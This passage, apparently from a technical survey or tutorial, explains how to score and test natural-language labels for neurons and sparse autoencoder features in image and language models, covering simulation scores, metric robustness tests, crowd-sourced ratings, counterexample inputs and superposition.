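A score of 1 means that the simulated activations worked as well as the real ones, and 0 means that they worked no better than a constant. This test takes far more computing than correlation, which was a reasonable substitute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation. They also considered that the explainer and simulator might succeed with labels that GPT-4 could use but people couldn't understand. When they checked, they found that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

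Oikarinen and Weng extended simulation to image networks, using SigLIP as the simulator. Their labels, which are weighted sums of concepts, had ablation scores more than three times as high as those of labels from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect.

### Two tests that a score should pass

A good score should fall when a correct label becomes too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. Both start with the list of inputs that fit the correct label. The missing-labels test removes each input with probability one half, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds randomly chosen inputs until the list is about twice as long, to imitate one that is too broad.

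The effect is easiest to see with a perfect label. Suppose it fits exactly the 200 passages that activate a neuron, out of 100,000.

| Score (invented case) | Perfect label | Half of the inputs missing | Twice as many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
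| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |

The last two rows are two versions of the AUC. INVERT's version, which Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC, compares the activations of inputs with and without the concept. The version they call AUC compares how well an active and an inactive input fit the label. Each version barely changes in one of the two tests.

Oikarinen and colleagues applied both tests to 18 scores. They used real neurons and other units from image and language models, as well as ideal neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases in every version of the tests.

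| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC |
| Failed with missing labels | Precision, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy, mean activation difference |
| Failed with extra labels | Recall, AUC, balanced accuracy, correlation on top and random inputs |
| Failed both | Accuracy, rank correlation, rank correlation on top and random inputs |
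| Unclear | Inverse AUPRC, WPMI (similar to CLIP-Dissect's formula) |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision at every level of recall as the researcher relaxes how well an input must fit the label to count. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones. The mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs that fit the label minus the average on those that don't. Rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, replaces every value with its rank, so the order of the many inactive inputs largely determines the score.

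Recall never fell in the extra-labels test, which is the worst possible result, because adding inputs to a label can't reduce the share of active inputs that fit it. Researchers very often evaluate labels by showing raters a neuron's top examples and asking whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this amounts to measuring recall, so it has the same problem. Network Dissection's raters did roughly this task, so they could not have noticed labels that were too broad.

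Most of the other failures happen because concepts are rare. When a neuron is active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall passes the extra-labels test. As the neuron becomes active less often, inactive inputs that don't fit the label outnumber all other inputs, and any score that includes them as correct predictions approaches its maximum regardless of the label. Sparse autoencoder features are active very rarely by design, so the choice of score matters even more for them.

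The tests add and remove inputs at random, whereas a real label that is too broad usually covers related things, such as all animals instead of all dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got almost the same results. Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but it changes if a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations. Correlation doesn't change, because it is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average.

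### Which scores pick out the right label

Another way to compare scores is to use neurons whose correct label is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored each of these neurons against every label on a list, then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the wrong ones. A result of 1 means every correct pair scored above every wrong pair, and random guessing gives about 0.

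| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | 0.09 |

The scores that passed both tests ranked highest, and correlation was usually the best. Scores that need an activation threshold did somewhat worse, even though the researchers tuned the threshold for each score on a separate 5% of the neurons. They suggest that thresholds discard useful information and that no single threshold suits every neuron in a layer.

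Precision came close to F1 despite failing the missing-labels test, possibly because most of the wrong labels in such a list name entirely different things and few are narrower versions of the right one. The comparison also uses output neurons, which are unusually easy because training pushes each one to respond to a single class. Nothing pushes a hidden neuron to match any phrase, so a score that works well here could still work poorly on hidden neurons.

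### Why top and random inputs hide broad labels

Correlation worked well when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it over all inputs, but badly when they used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations plus 25 random ones. Bills and colleagues had good reason to mix inputs this way, because a small random sample often contains no passage that activates the neuron.

But this mixture makes broad labels look good. In the invented case, the top 0.2% of passages are exactly the 200 active ones. Of 25 drawn from these, "number with a unit" fits about 24 and "stated temperature" about 19. "Number with a unit" fits 3% of all passages, so it fits an average of 0.75 of the 25 random ones. In about half of all draws, the random passages include no inactive passage that fits this label, so the sample contains no evidence that the label is too broad.

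| Label (invented case) | Correlation on 25 top and 25 random passages | Correlation on all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated temperature | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Number with a unit | 0.92 | 0.24 |

The middle column covers the case where one random passage fits "number with a unit" and none fits "stated temperature". Even with that counterexample, "number with a unit" gets the higher score, though it is the worse label.

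Huang and colleagues made the same argument about OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 XL, which used five top and five random passages. They imagined a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every passage with "2001", but the score can drop only if one of the five random passages contains that year. If 1% of all passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The researchers also tested a sample of 300 real labels with scores of at least 0.8 and measured an average F1 of only 0.56 on sentences chosen to reveal both kinds of error.

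Later methods only partly solve this problem. The research group EleutherAI developed detection, an alternative to simulation that takes less compute. A language model is given a label and a few passages and predicts which passages activate the unit. In a variant called fuzzing, the passages have some tokens highlighted, and the model classifies the highlighting as correct or incorrect. Smaller models can do these tasks reliably, so researchers can test many more passages. EleutherAI draws five active passages from each tenth of the activation range, which is a clear improvement on using only top examples, and adds 20 random inactive ones. But 20 random passages would contain only 0.56 counterexamples to the label "number with a unit" on average.

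The average of 0.61 that Choi and colleagues reported for their labels has the same weakness. Only five of the 25 passages used for each score were random, so the average isn't comparable with a correlation of 0.61 over all inputs.

In principle, the researcher could correct for the mixture by weighting the passages. In the invented case, each of the 25 top passages stands for 8 active passages, while each random one stands for 4,000 passages, so a random counterexample should count 500 times as much as a top example. The corrected score would be about right on average, but it would vary greatly depending on whether the 25 random passages happened to include a counterexample. Choosing the inputs more carefully at the start is a better method.

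### Asking people about the whole range of activations

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared labelling methods for image networks in *Beyond Top Activations*. They wanted to correlate a neuron's activations, over their whole range, with people's judgments of whether each image fits the label. The probing dataset had 50,000 images. Having raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judge all of them would have cost about $600 for one label of one neuron, or close to $1 million for a few thousand neurons.

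To save money, the researchers used importance sampling. An image affects the correlation most if both its activation and its fit to the label are far from average, so these are the images worth showing to raters. The researchers didn't yet know how well each image fitted the label, so they used SigLIP's estimate:

chance of choosing an image ∝ |standardised activation × standardised SigLIP estimate|.

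A standardised value is the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. The researchers mixed the selection probabilities with a 20% share of random choice, so that every image had some chance of being shown. They then corrected for the uneven selection by weighting the images, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling received a tenth of the weight. This correction keeps the estimate right on average even when SigLIP is wrong, although SigLIP's errors make it less precise. In their experiments, this method needed about a thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same precision.

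The other difficulty was that raters make mistakes. By comparing their answers with the dataset's own labels for ten neurons, the researchers estimated that a rater was wrong about 23% of the time. Errors at this rate greatly distort the score when a concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a rater would correctly mark 77 of them and wrongly mark 2,277 others. A neuron that responded perfectly to lizards would then have a correlation of 0.13 with the rater's answers.

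Having several raters look at each image helps, but a majority vote still ignores how rare the concept is. The researchers used Bayes' rule instead:

P(present | ratings) = P(ratings | present) × P(present) / (P(ratings | present) × P(present) + P(ratings | absent) × P(absent)).

Suppose 5% of images show a concept, raters are wrong 23% of the time, and two of three raters say that a particular image shows the concept. A majority vote would count it as present, but Bayes' rule gives only a 15% probability that it is, because two mistakes about an image without the concept are more likely than such a rare concept being there. If all three raters say yes, the probability rises to 66%. The researchers could also replace the flat 5% with SigLIP's estimate for the particular image. Combining ratings this way cut the number needed per image to about a third.

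With both techniques, the study cost $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000. It covered 100 neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. Three raters judged 180 images for each neuron and label. The preprint, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gave more optimistic figures. It estimated a rater error of 13%, based on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", and a cost reduction from $108,000 to $720, with two raters and 90 images.

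### Which labelling methods did best

The researchers could not afford to test every method on people, so they first compared the methods by simulation with SigLIP. They dropped MILAN and Network Dissection, which had the lowest correlations on both networks. Network Dissection probably scored low because its list of concepts lacks the animal species needed to describe late neurons in these networks. The five remaining methods had to describe each neuron with a single label, so the linear explanations from Oikarinen and Weng contained only one concept instead of a weighted sum. The table shows the average correlations over both networks.

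| Method | Bayes' rule without SigLIP | Bayes' rule with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations (one concept) | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 |

Across both ways of combining ratings, averages for the same five methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 in the preprint and from 0.09 to 0.16 in the final study.

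Linear explanations scored highest with or without SigLIP's estimates, but their lead was much larger with them. This may be partly because the method also uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so the labels and the estimates could share the same mistakes. Without SigLIP's estimates, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was too small to rule out chance in either network. Linear explanations also aim for a high correlation over the whole range of activations, which is what the study measured, while the other methods concentrate on the highest activations. This is an advantage for predicting a neuron's activation on ordinary images, but it matters less to someone who only cares about the strongest responses.

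More surprisingly, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which both use language models to write labels, did no better than the much simpler CLIP-Dissect. Labelling 100 neurons with MAIA cost $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for the vision transformer. The researchers' explanation is that labels based on top examples tend to be too specific, and that language models' labels vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. Some of MAIA's labels were the best that any method produced for a neuron, while others missed the concept completely.

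The study used GPT-4o for MAIA and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for Describe-and-Dissect, both far behind current models. Stronger models would probably make fewer outright mistakes, but they might still produce labels that are too specific, because that problem comes from the examples the model receives.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means

A label with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. It is better than a random label, which would score about 0, but it predicts the neuron's activation on a given input poorly.

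A label that is far too broad can have the same correlation as one that is far too narrow, so it helps to report precision and recall as well. In the invented case, "number with a unit" has a correlation of 0.24 because it fits thousands of inactive passages. A label that fitted only 12 of the 200 active passages, and no inactive ones, would have the same correlation.

A low score may also have a cause other than a poor label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scores of this kind don't separate how interpretable a unit is from how well the labelling and scoring worked. In the image study, at least four things could have lowered the correlations.

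Bayes' rule reduces the effect of rater error but can't eliminate it. The raters often disagreed about which images fitted a label, though the researchers disagreed much less when they rated images themselves. Some disagreement came from the labels, because MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could apply to a photograph.

A neuron that responds to two unrelated things can't get a high score from a label that names only one of them. One ResNet-50 neuron, for example, was active on both trains and invertebrates. When Oikarinen and Weng's method could use several concepts per neuron, its average correlation in the SigLIP simulation rose from 0.24 to 0.38 for ResNet-50 and from 0.30 to 0.35 for the vision transformer.

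**Graded responses.** A yes-or-no label loses some correlation whenever activations vary among the images that fit it.

A label's score depends partly on the neuron itself. Several neurons in the vision transformer had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. The same methods and raters produced no very high scores for ResNet-50, whose neurons are active more often and on more different things. This suggests that many of its neurons don't match any short phrase.

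Work on language models also suggests that low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. OpenAI found that labels scored higher in models it trained with different activation functions, and lower in larger subject models. Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in a layer that were easier to label than its neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to match the activations predicted from the label, and repeated the labelling and adjustment. In the layer they examined, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the procedure optimised them for the score, and the scores come from top and random passages. But such a large gap would be hard to explain if neurons scored badly only because of poor labelling.

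A researcher can narrow down the cause of a low score by running the same procedure on a neuron whose concept is known. If the label "lizard" also scores low on the "lizard" output neuron, the problem is probably the ratings or the choice of inputs. Researchers can also score several labels for the same neuron on the same inputs. Rater error and the neuron's complexity affect all of these scores, so a clear difference between two labels still suggests which one fits better, even if both score low.

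The individual errors are often more informative than any score. For the invented temperature neuron, the label "stated temperature" misses 50 active passages and fits 150 inactive ones. The label would need to be broader if most of the 50 mentioned fevers without giving a number, and narrower if most of the 150 gave temperatures in kelvin.

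## Testing the label on inputs made to break it

Recorded data contain few of the inputs on which rival labels disagree. For example, temperatures in ordinary text usually appear as a number with a degree sign. The labels "stated temperatures" and "numbers with a degree sign" therefore predict the same activations on nearly all passages that mention a temperature, and even thousands of these passages may not show which label is right.

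Drawing a larger random sample is slow. If one passage in 10,000 states a temperature in kelvin, a researcher needs about 30,000 random passages for a 95% chance of including one. Sampling from the neuron's active inputs doesn't help if the neuron ignores kelvin, because those inputs won't include any kelvin passages. A researcher who suspects the neuron ignores kelvin can write a test input such as "Nitrogen boils at 77 K" in a few seconds.

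### Writing the inputs

A good test set contains unusual inputs that fit the label, as well as near misses, which resemble the top examples but don't fit. Here are some for the label "stated temperatures".

| Input (invented) | Fits the label? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| It was twenty below on the ridge. | Yes | Whether the neuron needs digits or a degree sign |
| Set the smoker to 225 °F. | Yes | Whether it responds to another scale |
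| Nitrogen boils at 77 K. | Yes | Whether it responds to a rare unit |
| Turn the dial by 20°. | No | Whether a degree sign is enough |
| The café is 20 km away. | No | Whether any unit is enough |
| She has a degree in chemistry. | No | Whether the word "degree" is enough |
| It was bitterly cold on the ridge. | No | Whether cold is enough without a number |

If the neuron is inactive on any of the first three sentences, the label is too broad. If it is active on any of the last four, the label is too narrow or names the wrong property. The most informative pairs differ in only one respect, like the two sentences about the ridge, which describe the same cold although only one gives a temperature.

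*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that the label determines which changes to the input should leave a unit's response intact. A unit labeled with a grammatical pattern should respond to that pattern whatever words it contains, but a unit labeled with a particular word may stop responding when a synonym replaces that word.

Real labels often fail on inputs that have the right meaning but look different. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. The test used sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 3 27B and 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose published labels described a subject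 or meaning. A label such as "violent content" implies that the feature will also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The features missed the Serbian versions up to four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. They missed Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as Latin Serbian, although the two versions match letter for letter.

The factor of four is probably too high as a general estimate, because Karne chose features that were already active on the English and Russian sentences. Karne also read each feature only at the last token, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. The comparison between the two alphabets favours neither, and it shows that spelling alone can affect whether a feature responds. Someone who uses a "violent content" feature to monitor a model could therefore miss violent text in some languages, with no sign of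 this gap in the label.

Near misses can be just as damaging to a label. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) used near misses for 260 visual concepts to test claims about regions of the human brain. For "person surfing", a language model might suggest related pictures such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing. An image editor made other near misses by removing the concept from existing pictures while changing as little else as possible, for example by replacing a human face with an animal's. The researchers compared each region's response to the concept with its response to the near misses that activated it most. Over 70% of the regions that earlier methods would have chosen for their strong responses failed this test. The study examined brain regions instead of single neurons and relied largely on predicted responses, but the same problem arises wherever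 a concept usually appears with something else.

Researchers can also find near misses automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, uses passages that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. It also has two language models test each other's labels, so that neither evaluates its own labels. The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando writes and runs such test cases itself, with a default target of 80% accuracy.

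### An audit of GPT-4's labels

In the best-known test of this kind, Huang and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They measured an average F1 of 0.56. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the label. They checked the results by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

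The labels had an average precision of 0.64, meaning that the neurons were inactive on more than a third of the inputs that fitted their labels. The average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the inputs that activated the neurons did not fit their labels. The labels were still much better than random ones, which had an F1 of zero.

The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, so a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better label within this group. Simulation scores may still be useful over a wider range. All 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation for a correlation to show up in, and labels with scores of 0.2 might have done much worse. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as active, which is a demanding standard for labels that GPT-4 had written from top-activating examples.

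Some of the errors were surprising.

| GPT-4's label | Active, as predicted | Fits the label, but inactive | Active, but doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | A sentence about revamping a website |
| Colour-related words | Violet | Magenta | A sentence about opening a bakery |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | A sentence about a software engineer |
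| Technology words, especially Linux and robots | Raspberry Pi | Ubuntu | A sentence about a restraining order |

Together, the two kinds of error can suggest a better label. The neuron that GPT-4 labelled "days of the week" was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when "on" came before them. It was inactive on the names of days when "on" did not come before them. It therefore seems to have responded to certain names after "on", as in "on Wednesday" and "on Facebook". Top examples that all contained phrases such as "on Wednesday" would not have revealed this.

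Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in only one adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations were similar for both, so it probably responded to statements about the size of a change, whether large or small. The researchers inspected 100 labels with errors of this kind and found at least six in which the neuron also responded to the opposite of its label. In most of the other cases, the extra inputs were unrelated to the label but had something in common with one another, which suggests that the neurons were polysemantic.

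Labels about spelling and other aspects of form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Training a simple classifier on 16 neurons with similar labels raised F1 to 0.73, but using 16 randomly chosen neurons gave 0.69. With that many neurons, the classifier could find most of the information whatever their labels were. The labels did even worse in the study's other half, which tested whether the network used the neurons as the labels suggested.

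### Vague wording

A test can only be as precise as the label it tests. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether this label covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Labels with "specifically" or "particularly" have a similar problem. If a neuron's label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it is unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark.

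How we read a label can change its score a lot. One of GPT-4's labels was "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". Suppose a test has ten sentences about places in Shanghai and ten about places elsewhere, and the neuron is active only on the first ten. The label's precision is 0.5 if we read it as covering all locations and 1 if we read it as covering only Shanghai. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests. This is fair to the labels, but it keeps the scores from reflecting this problem.

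They suggest writing explanations in a programming language or another formalism with exact rules. This would work for "four-digit years", but it is hard to see how it would work for "sarcasm". A more modest solution is to state in the label what it includes and excludes. GPT-4o mini's label "references to temperature and its variations", from Neuronpedia, could mean variations of the word or changes in temperature. "The word 'temperature' in any form, but not statements of how hot something is" is less elegant, but two people would choose much the same test sentences for it.

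### Generating images from a label

For image networks, software can produce the test inputs. CoSy, the method that Kopf and colleagues used to compare labelling methods, generates images from a label and compares the neuron's activations on them with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. Besides the AUC, it calculates a standardised difference:

difference = (average on generated images − average on control photographs) / standard deviation on control photographs.

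The researchers first checked whether generated images were suitable substitutes for photographs. They used output neurons from four image classifiers, where the right label is the class name. Generated images activated these neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The right labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels.

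For hidden neurons, the choice of score affects which labelling method looks best. INVERT had a slightly higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, but CLIP-Dissect had the larger standardised difference, 4.98 against 4.62. The image generator can also cause a low score. MILAN, which did badly on both measures, often produced labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". These may be correct for some neurons, but they specify little about what a text-to-image model should draw.

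Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, used generated images to reject labels as well as to score them. Their method, SIEVE, starts by selecting neurons with a clear preference, whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times the median. It takes the 20 images that activate a neuron most, crops them to the active region and sorts the crops into groups of similar pictures. CLIP then picks the two best concepts from a list for each group. Finally, SIEVE generates images of each concept and calculates

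activation rate = generated images above the threshold / all generated images,

where the threshold is the activation that only 1% of the original images exceed. One neuron in ResNet-18 had two candidate labels from this process. "Curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, but "small round beards" had only 0.26, so SIEVE rejected it.

The average activation rate for a late layer of ResNet-50 was 86% for SIEVE and 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the next best method. Even 58% is far above the 1% expected for ordinary images. But the comparison favours SIEVE, because SIEVE discards every label with an activation rate below the average and then averages the rest. For example, if four labels have rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, discarding the lower two raises the average from 60% to 85% without improving any label. Without this step, SIEVE's average was 73%, and some of its remaining advantage may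 come from skipping neurons with no clear preference. Users may still prefer fewer, more reliable labels.

The method also depends on what the image generator can produce. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's average fell to 75% and CLIP-Dissect's to 43%. The generated images differed from real aerial views in perspective and texture, so images made from a correct label could still fail to activate the neuron.

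### Digital twins of monkey neurons

*Letting the neural code speak* used the same approach to test its descriptions of neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V4. It used digital twins, artificial networks that predict how a particular recorded neuron would respond to an image. The twins are necessary because a monkey can look at only a limited number of pictures during a recording, while a twin can process more than a million.

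The researchers built the twins for V4 from recordings of monkeys looking at natural images. They ran the same images through an existing image classifier, which turned each one into a list of numbers. For each neuron, they found the weights that best converted these numbers into the recorded response. They tested the twins on new images and kept only those whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average response. This left 205 V4 neurons, or 52% of those recorded.

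Each twin then processed 1.2 million photographs. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro described the 15 that activated the neuron most and summarised what they had in common. One neuron's summary described a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye. An image generator drew new pictures from the summary, and software rotated, resized and shifted them to find the arrangement with the highest predicted response.

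For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the best new picture had a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs with the same adjustments reached this level for 8.8% of neurons. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 84.4% for the new pictures and zero for the random photographs. The summaries therefore contained information about what activates these neurons.

The test behind the 96.1% is easier to pass than it sounds, because each neuron needed only one successful picture, and about 60,000 of the original photographs also exceed the 95th percentile. The researchers have not yet shown the new pictures to a monkey, so the result depends on the twins correctly predicting responses to unusual images. They also excluded almost half of the recorded V4 neurons because the twins predicted their responses poorly, and these neurons may also be harder to describe.

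Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked nearly as well in V4. In V1, where neurons respond to simple properties such as the angle of an edge, they worked for only 56.6% of neurons, compared with 23.5% for random images. The researchers suggest that language, or the image generator, may be too imprecise for such properties.

### Combining written and natural text

FADE, the set of four scores from Puri and colleagues, combines generated inputs with natural ones for language models. Clarity, the score that uses generated inputs, depends on how well the activations separate texts written to fit the label from random natural texts:

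clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|.

An AUC of 0.5 gives a clarity of 0, and an AUC of 1 gives 1. The vertical bars turn negative results positive, so an AUC of 0.1 gives 0.8. Neurons that respond to a concept with unusually low activations can therefore also score high.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts. A language model rates whether each text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the researchers discard the partial cases. Purity uses the same ratings but ranks the texts by activation. For each text that fits the label, the researchers calculate what share of the texts up to and including it fit, then average these shares. If only the first and third of five texts fit, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the purity is 0.83.

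Faithfulness measures how far changing the unit's activation can increase the share of the model's continuations that express the concept:

faithfulness = (highest share − share with the unit at zero) / (1 − share with the unit at zero).

If the share rises from 2% to 20%, the score is 0.18.

These scores can reveal faults that a single score misses. Puri and colleagues tested Choi and colleagues' labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% of labels by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

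In Google's Gemma 2 2B, labels for neurons had a higher average clarity than labels for sparse autoencoder features (0.67 against 0.57) but a lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). Features tend to respond to fewer things than neurons do, but a label has to be very precise to produce new texts that activate a feature. Labels for an autoencoder with four times as many features had an even lower clarity (0.46), possibly because its features divided concepts more finely. Average faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for features, but this comparison isn't fair because the researchers multiplied each neuron's existing activations, while they set features to multiples of the highest activation they had observed.

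### Why these tests favour narrow labels

Generated inputs can show that a label is too broad, but rarely that it is too narrow. For the imaginary neuron that responds to pets, the label "dog" would score as well as "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues trace the problem to how these tests decide which inputs fit the label. An image generated from the word "dog" counts as a dog, but a control photograph of a dog does not, because nobody has checked what the control photographs show. Researchers therefore tend to choose scores that such mistakes hardly affect, including the two in CoSy. But these scores fail the missing-labels test, which imitates a label that is too narrow. CoSy's version of the AUC fell noticeably in only 53% of cases, and a simple difference in average activation fell in 60%.

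A narrow label can even score higher than the correct one if it names only the inputs with the highest activations. Suppose that sentences generated from "oven temperatures" give the invented temperature neuron an average activation of 6.1, while those generated from "stated temperatures", which include cold days and fridges, give 3.5. If control sentences average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised difference is 12.0 for the narrow label and 6.8 for the correct one.

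Natural text doesn't always solve this problem. FADE's purity falls if other texts activate a unit as strongly as those that fit the label. But the temperature neuron activates most strongly on sentences about ovens, as these five from the earlier recordings and tests show.

| Sentence (invented) | Activation (invented) | Fits "oven temperatures"? |
|---|---|---|
| Roast the peppers at 240 °C. | 6.3 | Yes |
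| Bake the loaf at 230 °C. | 6.2 | Yes |
| The temperature in Seville reached 41 °C. | 5.0 | No |
| Expect 6 °C overnight along the coast. | 2.2 | No |
| The parcel weighs 20 kg. | 0.1 | No |

The two sentences that fit the label have the highest activations, so purity and responsiveness are both 1. But four sentences have activations above the threshold of 1.0, and only two of them fit the label, so the label's recall is 0.5.

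Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on natural ones, then combining them into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did. Another option is to have a separate model check every input for the concept, including the control photographs. Both options still depend on the natural data containing the missing cases.

### Does the neuron track temperature?

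None of these scores tests whether an activation tracks an amount. To test this for the temperature neuron, a researcher can vary only the value in the sentence "The display shows 20 °C", from −20 °C to 100 °C in steps of 20. The sentence doesn't contain the word "temperature" or mention weather or cooking, so those cues can't explain the response.

The researcher then repeats the test in Fahrenheit, using

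°F = 1.8 × °C + 32,

so that 20 °C becomes 68 °F. Two control sentences are "The display shows 20 km" and "It is freezing outside". The possible labels predict different patterns.

| Possible label | From −20 °C to 100 °C | 68 °F compared with 20 °C | 20 km | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "temperature" | inactive | both inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Hot or cold weather | inactive | both inactive | inactive | active |
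| A stated temperature | active and level | equal | inactive | inactive |
| Any number with a unit | active and level | equal | active | inactive |
| The stated temperature, in degrees | changes with the temperature | equal | inactive | inactive |
| The size of the number | changes with the number | different | same as 20 °C | inactive |

The test is whether the same temperature produces the same activation in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It isn't enough for the activation to rise with temperature in both scales. A higher temperature has a higher number in either scale, so a neuron that responds to the size of the number would also show a rise in both.

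| Temperature | Activation in Celsius (invented) | Activation in Fahrenheit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 °C or −4 °F | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0 °C or 32 °F | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 °C or 68 °F | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 40 °C or 104 °F | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 60 °C or 140 °F | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 80 °C or 176 °F | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 100 °C or 212 °F | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The activation is 0.1 for "20 km" and 0.4 for "freezing", both below the threshold. The two temperature columns nearly match, so the neuron's activation depends on the temperature and not the number. If it depended on the number, 32 °F would produce an activation of about 4.3, the value expected for 32 °C, instead of 1.8.

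In the Celsius column, most of the rise in activation happens between 0 °C and 40 °C, and the activation hardly changes after that, even though the correlation between temperature and activation is 0.93. "Tracks temperature" would therefore be too simple a label. A more accurate one is "stated temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, with activation rising mainly up to about 40 °C".

A single sentence could be unusual in some way, so the researcher should repeat the test with perhaps ten others, including some about fevers, engines and seawater.

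## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A label can fail the tests described so far because its wording is wrong or because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Rewording the label doesn't help with a polysemantic neuron, which needs several labels.

### Three concepts in two neurons

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own mixture of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in tiny networks that learned to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then recover the original. Each number in the long list stands for one concept and is zero when the concept is absent. If x is the long list and h is the short one, the network calculates

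h = Wx

recovered x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants.

Suppose a network has to store three concepts in two neurons, A and B, with b set to zero and these weights:

| Invented weights | Stated temperature | Chess notation | Legal clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

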